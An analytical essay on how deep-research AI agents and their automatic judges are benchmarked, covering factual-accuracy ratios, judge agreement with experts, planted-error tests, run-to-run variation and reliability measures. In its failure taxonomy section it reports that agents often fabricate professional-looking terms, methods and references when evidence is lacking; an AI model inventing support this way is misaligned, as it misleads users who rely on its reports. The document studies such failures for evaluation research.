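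If all the labels are correct, the share of Perplexity's statements that are true is between 58.9%, if every Unknown statement is false, and 85.2%, if every one is true. For Manus, the range is 82.3% to 96.1%. Leaving out the Unknown statements assumes that they are true as often as the others, which is probably too generous, since true facts tend to be easier to confirm. I would trust the range more than either single number, but the three separate shares are more useful still. The Wrong share matters most to a reader who can check the doubtful claims, while the Unknown share also matters to one who has to rely on the report as it stands.

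### Where current agents stand

The leading agents of 2025 have since had several successors, but these are hard to add to the tables because the launch announcements for the newest models are mostly about work other than deep research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) highlights coding, finance and the sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) has headings for professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, but none for deep research.

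DRACO provides the best recent evidence on reports, although it is for Fable 5.1, the model just before Fable 5.2. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic describes running the test with web search, a tool for opening pages, code execution and a limit of a million tokens. A judge marks each expert-written criterion as met or unmet, and a formula turns the verdicts into a normalised score. The criteria cover factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation and citations. Facts and quality count towards the same total, so an elegant but inaccurate report is less likely to score highest. However, the total doesn't show whether a report lost points for errors or for poor presentation.

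Anthropic made two changes that prevent a direct comparison with the original DRACO results. The original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 instead. According to the DRACO paper, as Anthropic cites it, changing the judge can shift systems' scores by 10 to 25 points without changing their ranking. Anthropic also graded only the final report, which the model saved to a file, while the original method graded the whole transcript. The report alone seems closer to what a user reads, but this change is another reason a higher score might not mean a better agent.

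Anthropic plots the score against the average cost per task as the model's effort setting goes from low to maximum, so the result is a curve rather than a single number. This is more informative than a league table because users pay for the extra effort, which doesn't always help. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, describes a coding test in which the maximum setting cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than the cheaper setting below it.

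The choice of search tests has also changed. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 had separate sections on BrowseComp, DRACO and DeepSearchQA, another test of difficult web searches. The September card for Fable 5.1 had a section on DRACO but not on the other two. One possible reason is that the scores were getting too high to be useful. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article on the July release, describes a table in which Opus 5 scored 90.8% for "agentic search", ahead of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses that heading for several tests, so the figure may not be for BrowseComp.

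OpenAI's evidence is mostly about using websites. *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, calls the model state of the art in browsing, with examples such as finding a paediatrician or an apartment. It reports that the model and its updated software finish tasks on the browsing benchmark Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as the previous version. Speed on tasks like these is weak evidence of whether a 40,000-character report is accurate or well argued.

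Google's newest models are also hard to rank. In Anthropic's comparison, as Franzen reports, Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on a test of business automation, but several rows had no score for Carbon. The effort settings also differed on the coding test FrontierCode, where Fable ran at its second-highest setting and Carbon at medium.

These results don't include comparable scores for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 on DeepResearch Bench, DRACO, BrowseComp or DeepSearchQA. The 2025 ranking may no longer hold, and the best coding model may not write the best reports.

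AA-Briefcase, a knowledge-work test in the same comparison, scores systems in two ways, which produced different winners. Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often, but Claude Opus 5.5 led the ranking based on head-to-head comparisons, by 1,800 points to 1,785. If these are Elo points, as in chess, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of the time, so the two are practically level in that ranking. This small disagreement matters less than Claude's fall from second to eighth in DeepResearchEval, but a buyer would still need to know which score an advertisement was quoting.

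Anyone with access to the 900 reports that Wang and colleagues collected in 2025 could compare the quality of old and new agents on one scale by running current agents on the same 100 tasks and having a single present-day judge grade the old and new reports together. A new fact-check would be less fair to the old agents, because their reports have had more time to go out of date.

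## Whether automatic judges can be trusted

DeepResearchEval's two rankings are only as reliable as the models that do the judging, Gemini 2.5 Pro for quality and GPT-5-mini for facts. Wang and colleagues tested both models, and the results were mostly reassuring. Judges do much worse when researchers test them by hiding a known error in a report.

### A second judge

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 score the same reports to test whether Gemini favours Google's agent. GPT-5 gave much lower scores, averaging 4.2 out of 10 compared with Gemini's 6.9. But seven of the nine agents kept their rank, and the other two, Qwen3 and Doubao, swapped places.

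| Agent | Quality (Gemini) | Quality (GPT-5) | Clarity (Gemini) | Clarity (GPT-5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.51 | 5.29 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.53 | 4.73 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI | 7.28 | 4.63 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 | 7.17 | 4.23 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| Doubao | 7.06 | 4.46 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Grok 4 | 6.92 | 4.18 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Perplexity | 6.86 | 4.08 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Manus | 5.95 | 3.60 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
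| DeepSeek | 5.25 | 2.72 | 8.4 | 4.0 |

As a judge, GPT-5 ranked Google's agent first and OpenAI's third, so favouritism doesn't explain the lead of Google's agent. The rank correlation between the GPT-5 and Gemini judges is 0.98 for overall quality but only 0.31 for clarity. For example, Gemini ranked Qwen3's reports fourth for clarity, while GPT-5 ranked them last.

GPT-5 apparently scored the reports using Gemini's criteria and weights, which would also account for some of the overall agreement. If those criteria reward the wrong things, both judges will too. Having GPT-5 write its own criteria would be a harder test.

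Wang and colleagues also ran Gemini three times. The ranking didn't change, and the standard deviation of an agent's average score was at most 0.08. This shows that the scores are repeatable, but a judge can make the same mistake every time. Similar scores were also to be expected because Gemini ran at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most likely output. Scores for single reports probably vary more than the averages. If the variation is independent from task to task, a standard deviation of 0.08 in an average of 100 scores corresponds to about 0.8 points for one report.

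### Checking the fact-checker

For the factual ratio, four experts labelled 80 statements, and Wang and colleagues compared their labels with those of GPT-5-mini, treating Wrong and Unknown as the same. The experts and GPT-5-mini agreed on 73% of the statements, but much of this agreement could be due to chance. In the main results, GPT-5-mini labelled about 70% of statements Right. If the experts also did so, the two would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

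But the experts may have made some of the mistakes. One expert, with help from GPT-5.2, re-examined 20 of the disagreements and sided with the checker in 70% of them. If the same share holds for all the disagreements, and if both sides were right whenever they agreed, the checker was right in about 92% of cases and the experts in about 81%.

Both assumptions are doubtful. With only 20 cases, the true share could be from about 48% to 85%. GPT-5.2 comes from the same company as the checker and may accept the same arguments. Nobody re-examined the statements on which the checker and the experts agreed, so any shared mistakes went unnoticed.

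In one of the published disagreements, the checker caught an error that the human labeller had missed. A report stated that training the language model DeepSeek V3 took 2,788 million GPU-hours and cost about $5.6 million. The human label was Right. The checker found DeepSeek's paper, which gives 2.788 million hours, and labelled the statement Wrong because the figure was a thousand times too high. The error is easy to miss, but dividing the report's cost by its hours gives a price of only a fifth of a cent per GPU-hour. The checker's second reason, that the $5.6 million was an outside estimate, was mistaken. DeepSeek's paper gives $5.576 million, assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

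In another case, Wang and colleagues ruled that the checker had been too strict. A report put the price of a basic AI triage system, which sorts patients by urgency, at $50,000 to $200,000. The checker found different ranges on companies' websites, some of them wider, but no authoritative source for this one, so it chose Unknown. The human label was again Right, and the re-check upheld it on the grounds that the original source gives exactly those figures. But the checker's list of evidence attributes the matching sentence to the "Provided Part", which seems to mean the section of the report under review. If so, the report was the only support for its own claim, and Unknown was a fair label.

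Experts' labels are a weak standard for checking claims in research reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in reports on their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80%.

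The specialists did much better as auditors, comparing an agent's evidence with the existing label and deciding which was stronger. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Letting an expert settle disagreements with a model's help, as Wang and colleagues did, is therefore sensible. But their re-check did not include hidden claims, which would have made it possible to tell whether GPT-5.2 was helping or misleading the expert.

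### Annotators who read the judge's reasons

The highest agreement figure comes from a study of DeepResearch Bench, where the judge reads each report next to a reference report. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) took ten reports that the judge had graded, half from OpenAI's agent and half from their own. Five annotators with research experience marked the judge's score and reasoning on each of the 254 criteria as reasonable or unreasonable. They marked 97.5% of the judgments as reasonable, and all five did so on 88.6% of the criteria.

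The annotators saw the judge's score and its argument before giving their opinion, which makes agreement much easier. An annotator who read a fluent justification might not look for something the judge had missed. "Reasonable" is also a lenient standard, since a 6 and an 8 could both be reasonable scores for the same analysis. The study shows that the judge's reasons rarely seemed unreasonable to people, but not that people would have given the same scores.

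Agreement is lower when automatic judges are compared with people who score independently. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with computer science or AI expertise compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual participant 68% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 58% of the time. By this measure the model is as good a judge as another expert, but matching experts who often disagree is a low standard, and the study used only ten pairs.

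### Judges on long documents

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) presents a larger comparison, LongJudgeBench. Its texts, which include research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and fiction, average about 9,250 tokens, compared with a few hundred in most earlier tests of judges. The benchmark measures judges against human judgments, and for most tasks accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same text as the humans.

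The best of 32 combinations of model and method reached 67.4%, and the average was 56.4%. Chen and colleagues compare these scores with 50% for random guessing. The 50% is only a rough baseline, because a judge also has to predict when humans call a tie, and a run that fails because the text is too long counts as wrong.

Judges' results on research reports depend heavily on the set of reports. On 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench, judges averaged 55% without a rubric and 71% with one. The experts who scored those reports agreed with each other 68% of the time, so the judges with a rubric did about as well as could be expected. On a new set of 640 reports with their original layout, tables and figures, judges averaged 42% without a rubric and 48% with one. Some of these reports came from prompts that deliberately introduced impressive-sounding authorities and hidden flaws in logic,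 which may partly explain the lower averages.

An automatic judge can give a high score to a broad response that barely answers the question. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on software syntax and general background, with only a few sentences on orientation. The model Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and the human score was 5.87.

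The order of the texts also affects which one a judge prefers. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two medical reviews in a pair, judges contradicted their first choice in 21% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. DeepResearchEval avoids this problem because its judge reads one report at a time.

### One planted error

People's preferences are a blurry standard, and they don't reveal which mistakes a judge misses. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, avoid preferences altogether. They take a good report, or the record of a good run, and have a language model introduce one error while leaving everything else alone. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise then confirm that the error is present in the new version and absent from the original. The judge scores the two versions separately, and its accuracy is

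accuracy = share of pairs in which S(original) > S(flawed)

where S is the judge's score. The sign is strict, so a tie counts as a miss. The original may contain other faults, but both versions share them. The 472 pairs fall into three groups:

- Reasoning (140 pairs): the agent repeats an earlier search, reflects without noticing what is missing, leaves out evidence it has found or makes some up. In one pair, the editing model added an invented Congressional Budget Office study to an agent's notes on tax rates.
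- Tool use (132 pairs): the agent picks the wrong tool, drops a condition of the request, searches for the wrong name or date, gets irrelevant results, credits a claim to the wrong source or states something that no source contains.
- Report quality (200 pairs): the report skips an important aspect, drifts off topic, cites the wrong source, gives no support for a conclusion, states something false, reads badly or contradicts itself.

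In the flawed version of one report on enriching crops with selenium, a one-letter change turns the recommended leaf spray from selenate into selenite, a different compound.

None of the 14 judges reached 55% overall in any group when scoring whole runs or reports. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, was best on reasoning with 45.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex was best on tool use with 54.5% and on report quality with 47.5%. A judge could also do much better in one group than in another. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 53.0% on tool use but 19.3% on reasoning. All of these models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

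A judge can score below 50% without preferring the flawed versions if it often gives both versions of a run the same rating. Qwen3-32B scored 0.0% on reasoning, almost certainly because it rated both versions of each run the same. When judges rate a whole run, they give a whole number from 1 to 5 on each of four dimensions, so a small error in a long run doesn't change the rating unless the judge deducts a full point on at least one dimension.

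Counting ties as misses is fair for a judge used in a benchmark, because a tie means the agent isn't penalized for the error. But some of the planted errors hardly deserve a lower score. One flawed report differs from the original only in saying "admit" instead of "admits", and few readers would mark a long report down for that. The error in the selenium report is more serious, because a grower who followed the report would buy the wrong compound.

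These results are more relevant to DeepResearchEval's quality scores than to its factual ratio, because REFLECT's judges worked only from the text in the prompt, while DeepResearchEval's fact-checker can search the web.

### Scoring one passage at a time

Judges did better when they scored a single step or passage instead of the whole text. These are the accuracies of four judges that used a rubric:

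| Judge | Reasoning: whole run | Reasoning: one step | Report: whole text | Report: one passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

The improvement is large, but it probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. The test gives the judge the altered passage, whereas a real judge would have to score every passage in a report without knowing which one was faulty, and would raise some false alarms. Scoring by passage was also worse than whole-text judging at detecting reports that had drifted from the question, since each paragraph may look fine separately.

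A rubric helped every judge in this comparison when it evaluated reports. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.9% when the model scored one passage at a time. When the judges evaluated records of runs, the rubric's effect was mixed and sometimes negative, especially for weaker judges.

*Time to REFLECT* also tests judges that compare two versions directly. The most accurate set-ups with commercial models did this and had the judge reason before its verdict, at a higher cost. But the two versions differ by only one edit, which is easy to find, whereas reports from two agents differ in every sentence. In a separate test, the judge had to score the original above all of four to seven flawed versions, and accuracy fell, mostly for the records of runs.

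### Why a judge can rank agents and still miss errors

The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because ranking agents by average quality is much easier than detecting one false claim. Suppose one agent's reports are always half a point better than another's, and a judge's score for any single report is off by about two points at random. On one task, the judge will score the better agent's report higher only about 57% of the time. Over 100 tasks, most of the random error cancels out, and the better agent will have the higher average about 96% of the time. Agents also often differ by more than half a point, while a pair in REFLECT may differ by one vowel.

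*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a benchmark of computer science questions. It compared an LLM judge's scores with experts' preferences, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.40 for the ranking of systems and 0.25 for individual reports. It rose to 0.60 and 0.36 on the cases where experts agreed with each other. The paper concludes that experts' preferences are suitable for checking a ranking of systems, but that to check a particular metric, such as citation quality, experts need to rate that metric directly.

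Averaging over several judges helps for the same reason. In *DEER*, Han and colleagues had five models score the same reports for overall quality. Reliability, where 1 is perfect consistency, was 0.48 for a single judge and 0.82 for the average of all five. This measures only whether the judges are consistent with each other, so an error they all make would raise it.

Averaging over more tasks doesn't remove a bias that affects every report from the same agent. If judges are too impressed by broad coverage, as Qwen3-Max was in the catalyst case, an agent that pads its reports will score too high on all 100 tasks. Mistakes that judges overlook distort the ranking only if some agents make more of them than others, in which case those agents will rank too high.

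### What a judge needs to see

Judges miss some errors because of what they are given to read. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw its source. Judges without the source flagged 73% to 80% of the text of an error-free answer as wrong, and those with the source still flagged 25% to 57%. The judges with the source also found 40% more of the real errors, but only under a generous rule for what counts as finding one.

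*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in medical agents' runs. Judges given only the final answer could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Giving judges the agent's actions and the patient records it retrieved helped a great deal, but rewording their instructions made little difference. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made judges worse at detecting misreported values.

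The number of scores a judge can choose from also matters. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 criteria. All three agreed with the labels more closely when they could only mark a criterion as met or not met than when they had a third option. DeepResearchEval's quality judge uses a much finer scale, scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 to two decimal places.

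The most useful addition to DeepResearchEval would be a set of planted errors of its own. Its designers could change one checked fact in each of 50 of the 900 reports, for instance by dividing a burger's sodium content by ten, then run the fact-checker on both versions. The altered statements would show how often the fact-checker catches a false claim, and the untouched ones how often it rejects a true one, neither of which can be worked out from its 73% agreement with experts.

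## What a score says about an agent's reliability

A factual ratio or quality score describes an agent's average performance across reports, but a user like Elena, the invented dietitian, has to decide whether to trust a single report. "Reliable" could mean at least five things here, and the usual benchmarks measure only some of them.

| Meaning of reliability | What a test needs | Usual benchmark design |
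| --- | --- | --- |
| Few false claims | A fact-check of each report | Measures it in part, as an average rate |
| The same quality on repeated runs | Several reports per task from each agent | Doesn't measure it |
| Admitting when evidence is missing | Some tasks without a full answer | Measures it in a few cases, such as DEEPWEB-BENCH |
| Few serious errors | Many reports, with errors graded by harm | Doesn't measure it |
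| Holding up on other tasks | New subjects and new wordings | Measures it only within its own mix of tasks |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take a similar list of properties from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and argue that accuracy can't stand in for them. An agent that always fails the same 20 tasks out of 100 scores 80%, and so does an agent that fails a different 20 each time. Users can learn which subjects the first agent handles badly and avoid using it for those, but they can't do this with the second because its failures are unpredictable.

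### One report per task

The main gap is the lack of repeated agent runs. For DeepResearchEval, Wang and colleagues collected one report per task from each system, 900 in all. They repeated only the judging, in three runs, so the stable scores don't show that Manus would write an equally good report if run again. Wang, Jin and colleagues did a similar check for LIFESEARCH, running each candidate judge three times on identical reports. The judge they chose gave the same verdict every time on 98.8% of the criteria.

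*TRACE* (2026) criticises the field's reliance on single-try scores as a "high-score illusion", because an agent could get one right answer through a sound method or by luck.

A single run per task still gives a usable average. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.078

If the 100 tasks are a fair sample of a larger pool, the agent would probably pass between 72% and 88% of that pool. That range doesn't apply to other kinds of tasks. It also doesn't show how likely the agent is to handle Elena's own request well, which it might do every time, half the time or never.

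### How much changes between runs

In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same open-ended cybersecurity prompt ten times in April 2026. They compared all 45 pairs of reports by overlap, the number of items in both reports divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.12 for named things, such as organisations, products and hacker groups, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses.

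A typical report contained 162 names and cited 79 pages. Two reports of that size would share about 35 names and one or two sources. Countries and known hacker groups recurred most often, while security products and techniques hardly recurred. For most kinds of name, new ones kept appearing at about the same rate through the tenth run.

Some of this variation doesn't make an agent unreliable. Ten competent analysts would also cite different pages, and two news sites can report the same fact. Pykälä and Kaski didn't compare the reports' conclusions or check their accuracy, and they stress that they studied one agent and one prompt. Elena could accept different sources each time if the sodium figures agreed. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) model variation in citations and also in answers and findings, where it should worry her.

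Google's agent doesn't seem unusual. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes markedly different reports from the same prompt in Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Some of the variation comes from outside the agent. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the predecessor of the agent trained with simulated search, found that a search engine returned noticeably different results when the same query was sent twice within a short interval, and the results diverged further after a week.

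Questions with short answers show how much an agent's marks vary between runs. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's o4-mini deep research agent eight times on each of 165 GAIA questions and 100 FRAMES questions, which require combining several documents. The agent averaged 40.0% on GAIA and 74.6% on FRAMES. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in marks on GAIA and 66% on FRAMES, and the rest came from differences between runs on the same question.

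If r is that share and p the average score, the chance that two runs on the same question get different marks is roughly

2 × (1 − r) × p × (1 − p)

This gives 18% for GAIA and 13% for FRAMES. So on nearly one GAIA question in five, a user who asked twice would get one right answer and one wrong one. The test's time limit may have raised these figures. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any run longer than 120 seconds as wrong. If they applied that limit to the deep research agent, which often needs much longer, one slow website could have caused a run to be marked wrong.

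### Five successes in a row

A user who sends an agent a similar request every week needs it to succeed every time. Pass^k measures this as the share of questions answered correctly in all of k tries. It can differ greatly from pass@k, which requires only one success. Suppose an agent gets a question right in five of six tries. Any four of those tries include a success, so pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 33%.

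If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and each try is independent, it will succeed five times in a row on a task only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With independent tries, 59% is the lowest five-in-a-row success rate, or pass^5, that an agent averaging 90% can have. If the agent instead always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the other one, its average and its pass^5 are both 90%. A benchmark with one try per task can't show where an agent falls between 59% and 90%.

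Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured reliability on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. They ran each of 18 models six times on every question, then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

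Small gaps in average score became large ones on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the strict measure, although refusals to answer account for 4.4 of those points. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries right and scored 92.4% on the strict measure. It would have scored about 70% (0.978¹⁶) if its tries had been independent, but it mostly failed the same few questions every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and the rest came from inconsistency between runs.

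These figures don't carry over directly to research reports. The models had no search tools and answered in a single turn, and errors in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had failed. An agent writing a report takes many more steps, so it has more chances to make mistakes, but it can also notice and correct them. The study does show that a model can score near 100% on single tries and still fail regularly on easy work.

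### Errors in a single report

An agent can make few false statements and still rarely write a report without one. Manus had the highest factual ratio in DeepResearchEval, with an average of 2.23 wrong statements per report. If errors occur independently, the share of reports with none is

e^(−2.23) ≈ 0.11

Only about 11% of the most accurate agent's reports would be free of errors. DeepSeek's agent had a worse factual ratio but wrote far less, averaging about 1.8 wrong statements per report. By the same calculation, 16% of its reports would be error-free. Gemini's long reports averaged about 4.2 wrong statements, so less than 2% would be error-free. A user who needs a report with no errors might do better with a short one from a slightly less accurate agent.

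Errors probably cluster, since one bad source can spoil several figures, and clustering would leave more reports with no errors than an even spread would. Wang and colleagues have a label for every checked statement, so they could count the reports with no Wrong label. Even those reports might contain errors that the fact-checker skipped or mislabelled.

The count also gives every error the same weight. For Elena's readers, a sodium figure that is 5% too low hardly matters, but a report that wrongly calls a burger soy-free could put someone with a soy allergy in hospital. A benchmark of 100 tasks is too small to measure reliably how often an agent makes such dangerous errors. If an agent makes one in 1% of its reports, there is a 37% chance that a set of 100 reports will contain none (0.99¹⁰⁰).

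### How the reports fail

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, classified the failures in about 1,000 reports written by agents of that year. The tasks came from DeepResearch Bench, and experts had rewritten them with more explicit requirements. Five language models generated labels for the failures, which the researchers merged into 51 concepts. Over three further rounds, in which experts labelled samples and discussed their disagreements, the researchers reduced these concepts to 14 types of failure.

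| Stage | Failure | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Misunderstanding the request | 10.6% |
| Reasoning | Shallow analysis | 11.1% |
| Reasoning | Too narrow a scope | 0.9% |
| Reasoning | Rigid planning | 5.6% |
| Retrieval | Too little outside information | 16.3% |
| Retrieval | Poor handling of information | 2.3% |
| Retrieval | Failure to combine information | 2.9% |
| Retrieval | Poor representation of information | 2.9% |
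| Retrieval | Failure to verify | 8.7% |
| Writing | Padding | 2.5% |
| Writing | Poor structure | 2.3% |
| Writing | Departing from the specifications | 10.7% |
| Writing | Lack of analytical rigour | 4.3% |
| Writing | Fabrication | 19.0% |

In fabrication, the most common type of failure, an agent invents professional-looking terms, methods or references. This tended to happen when agents had too little outside information, which suggests that they often fill a gap in the evidence instead of admitting it. The LiveBrowseComp experiments showed that agents also neglect evidence they do find. The percentages in the table are shares of failures, so they don't mean that one report in five contains a fabrication. Several of the agents were weak open systems, and current agents may fail differently.

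Zhang and colleagues turn the failure counts into scores with a formula that makes moderate failure rates look small. For E failures on 100 tasks, the score is

S = 100 × cos(E/100 × π/2)

Gemini's agent scored 97.2 for retrieval, and working backwards gives 15 failures. A reader who saw only the score would probably expect about three.

Agents also fail differently on different benchmarks. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) traced each failed run to the earliest stage at which the agent could no longer recover. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp came from the choice of search direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, where more of the failures came from putting the evidence together. A good GAIA score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well on tasks where the hard part is knowing where to search.

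Rewording a task can change an agent's result. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA and on a simulated customer-service desk, with five paraphrases of each task. Most models held up well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats, but several did noticeably worse on paraphrases. I would have expected the reverse, since a paraphrase doesn't change the work.

### When an average is enough

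Defenders of the usual design can reply that a benchmark exists to compare systems and track progress, and that averages are enough for both. Good evidence supports the claim about comparing systems. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and organise material, ran every model three times. Scores varied more when the agents had to search than when they all got the same input, but o3 and Grok stayed near the top and Qwen and Doubao near the bottom. In LIFESEARCH, the agents' ranking by average score closely matched a human ranking (rank correlation 0.89).

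Averages also vary much less than single results. *QRAE* (2026), a paper on shortening what search agents have to read, reports five complete runs of a standard agent. The standard deviation of its success rate was 0.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus, 1.1 on FRAMES and 3.1 on XBench-DeepSearch. A ten-point lead on any of these would be safe, but a three-point lead on XBench-DeepSearch could reverse if the agents were run again.

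For a more precise average, new tasks are a better use of money than repeated runs. Mustahsan and colleagues show this with the variance of an average over n tasks with T runs each:

variance = b/n + w/(n × T)

Here b is the variance between tasks and w is the variance between runs on the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. If two-thirds of the variance is between tasks for the agent that passes 80% of 100 tasks, running every task five times would cut the margin of error from 8 points to about 6.7. Spending the same money on 500 different tasks would cut it to 3.5.

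So the defenders are right about a company that wants hundreds of drafts for its staff to check, if the tasks resemble its own and the gap between the agents' scores is larger than the margin of error. Their reply doesn't help someone who will act on a single report. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

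Averages work less well for tracking progress, because accuracy can improve more than reliability does. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months, running each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably, while their overall measure of reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA.

### Adding a reliability test

A test of repeated runs need not cost more than DeepResearchEval does now. It could use 20 of the 100 tasks, with five reports on each, all collected in the same week so that the web hardly changes. Graders would compare the main figures and recommendations across the five reports and ignore differences in sources. They could also calculate pass^5 if a passing standard were fixed in advance. Twenty tasks would give only a rough figure, but it would usually be enough to tell an agent near 59% from one near 90%.

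Complete search logs would help show whether a difference came from the search results or from the writing, but developers often don't release them. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

Unanswerable tasks would test whether an agent admits that evidence is missing. For example, a task might ask for the sodium content of a burger whose maker has never published it. Each such task needs a matching task with a published answer, or an agent could score well by always saying it can't find the answer. This is the easiest addition to borrow, because DEEPWEB-BENCH already mixes answerable and unanswerable tasks, and LIFESEARCH has tasks that require the agent to acknowledge gaps or justify an estimate.

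Testers could also ask the agent how confident it is, as Rabanser and colleagues did after each task. Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate than older models' was. On GAIA, however, recent models are not noticeably better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help Elena choose which reports to check.

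Weighting errors by harm is harder. Rabanser and colleagues give a violation of the rules a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity, and calculate safety as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent with a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a minor violation in 4% of tasks, although most people would much prefer the second. Rabanser and colleagues recognize this danger of averaging and keep safety out of their overall reliability score. Anyone publishing a research benchmark should go further and report the number of serious errors next to any weighted score.

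If 1% of an agent's reports contain a serious error, testers would need about 300 reports from that agent to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, three times as many as DeepResearchEval collected per agent. They could use fewer by choosing subjects where serious errors are more likely, such as allergens, drug doses and product recalls, but the resulting error rate wouldn't apply to ordinary requests.
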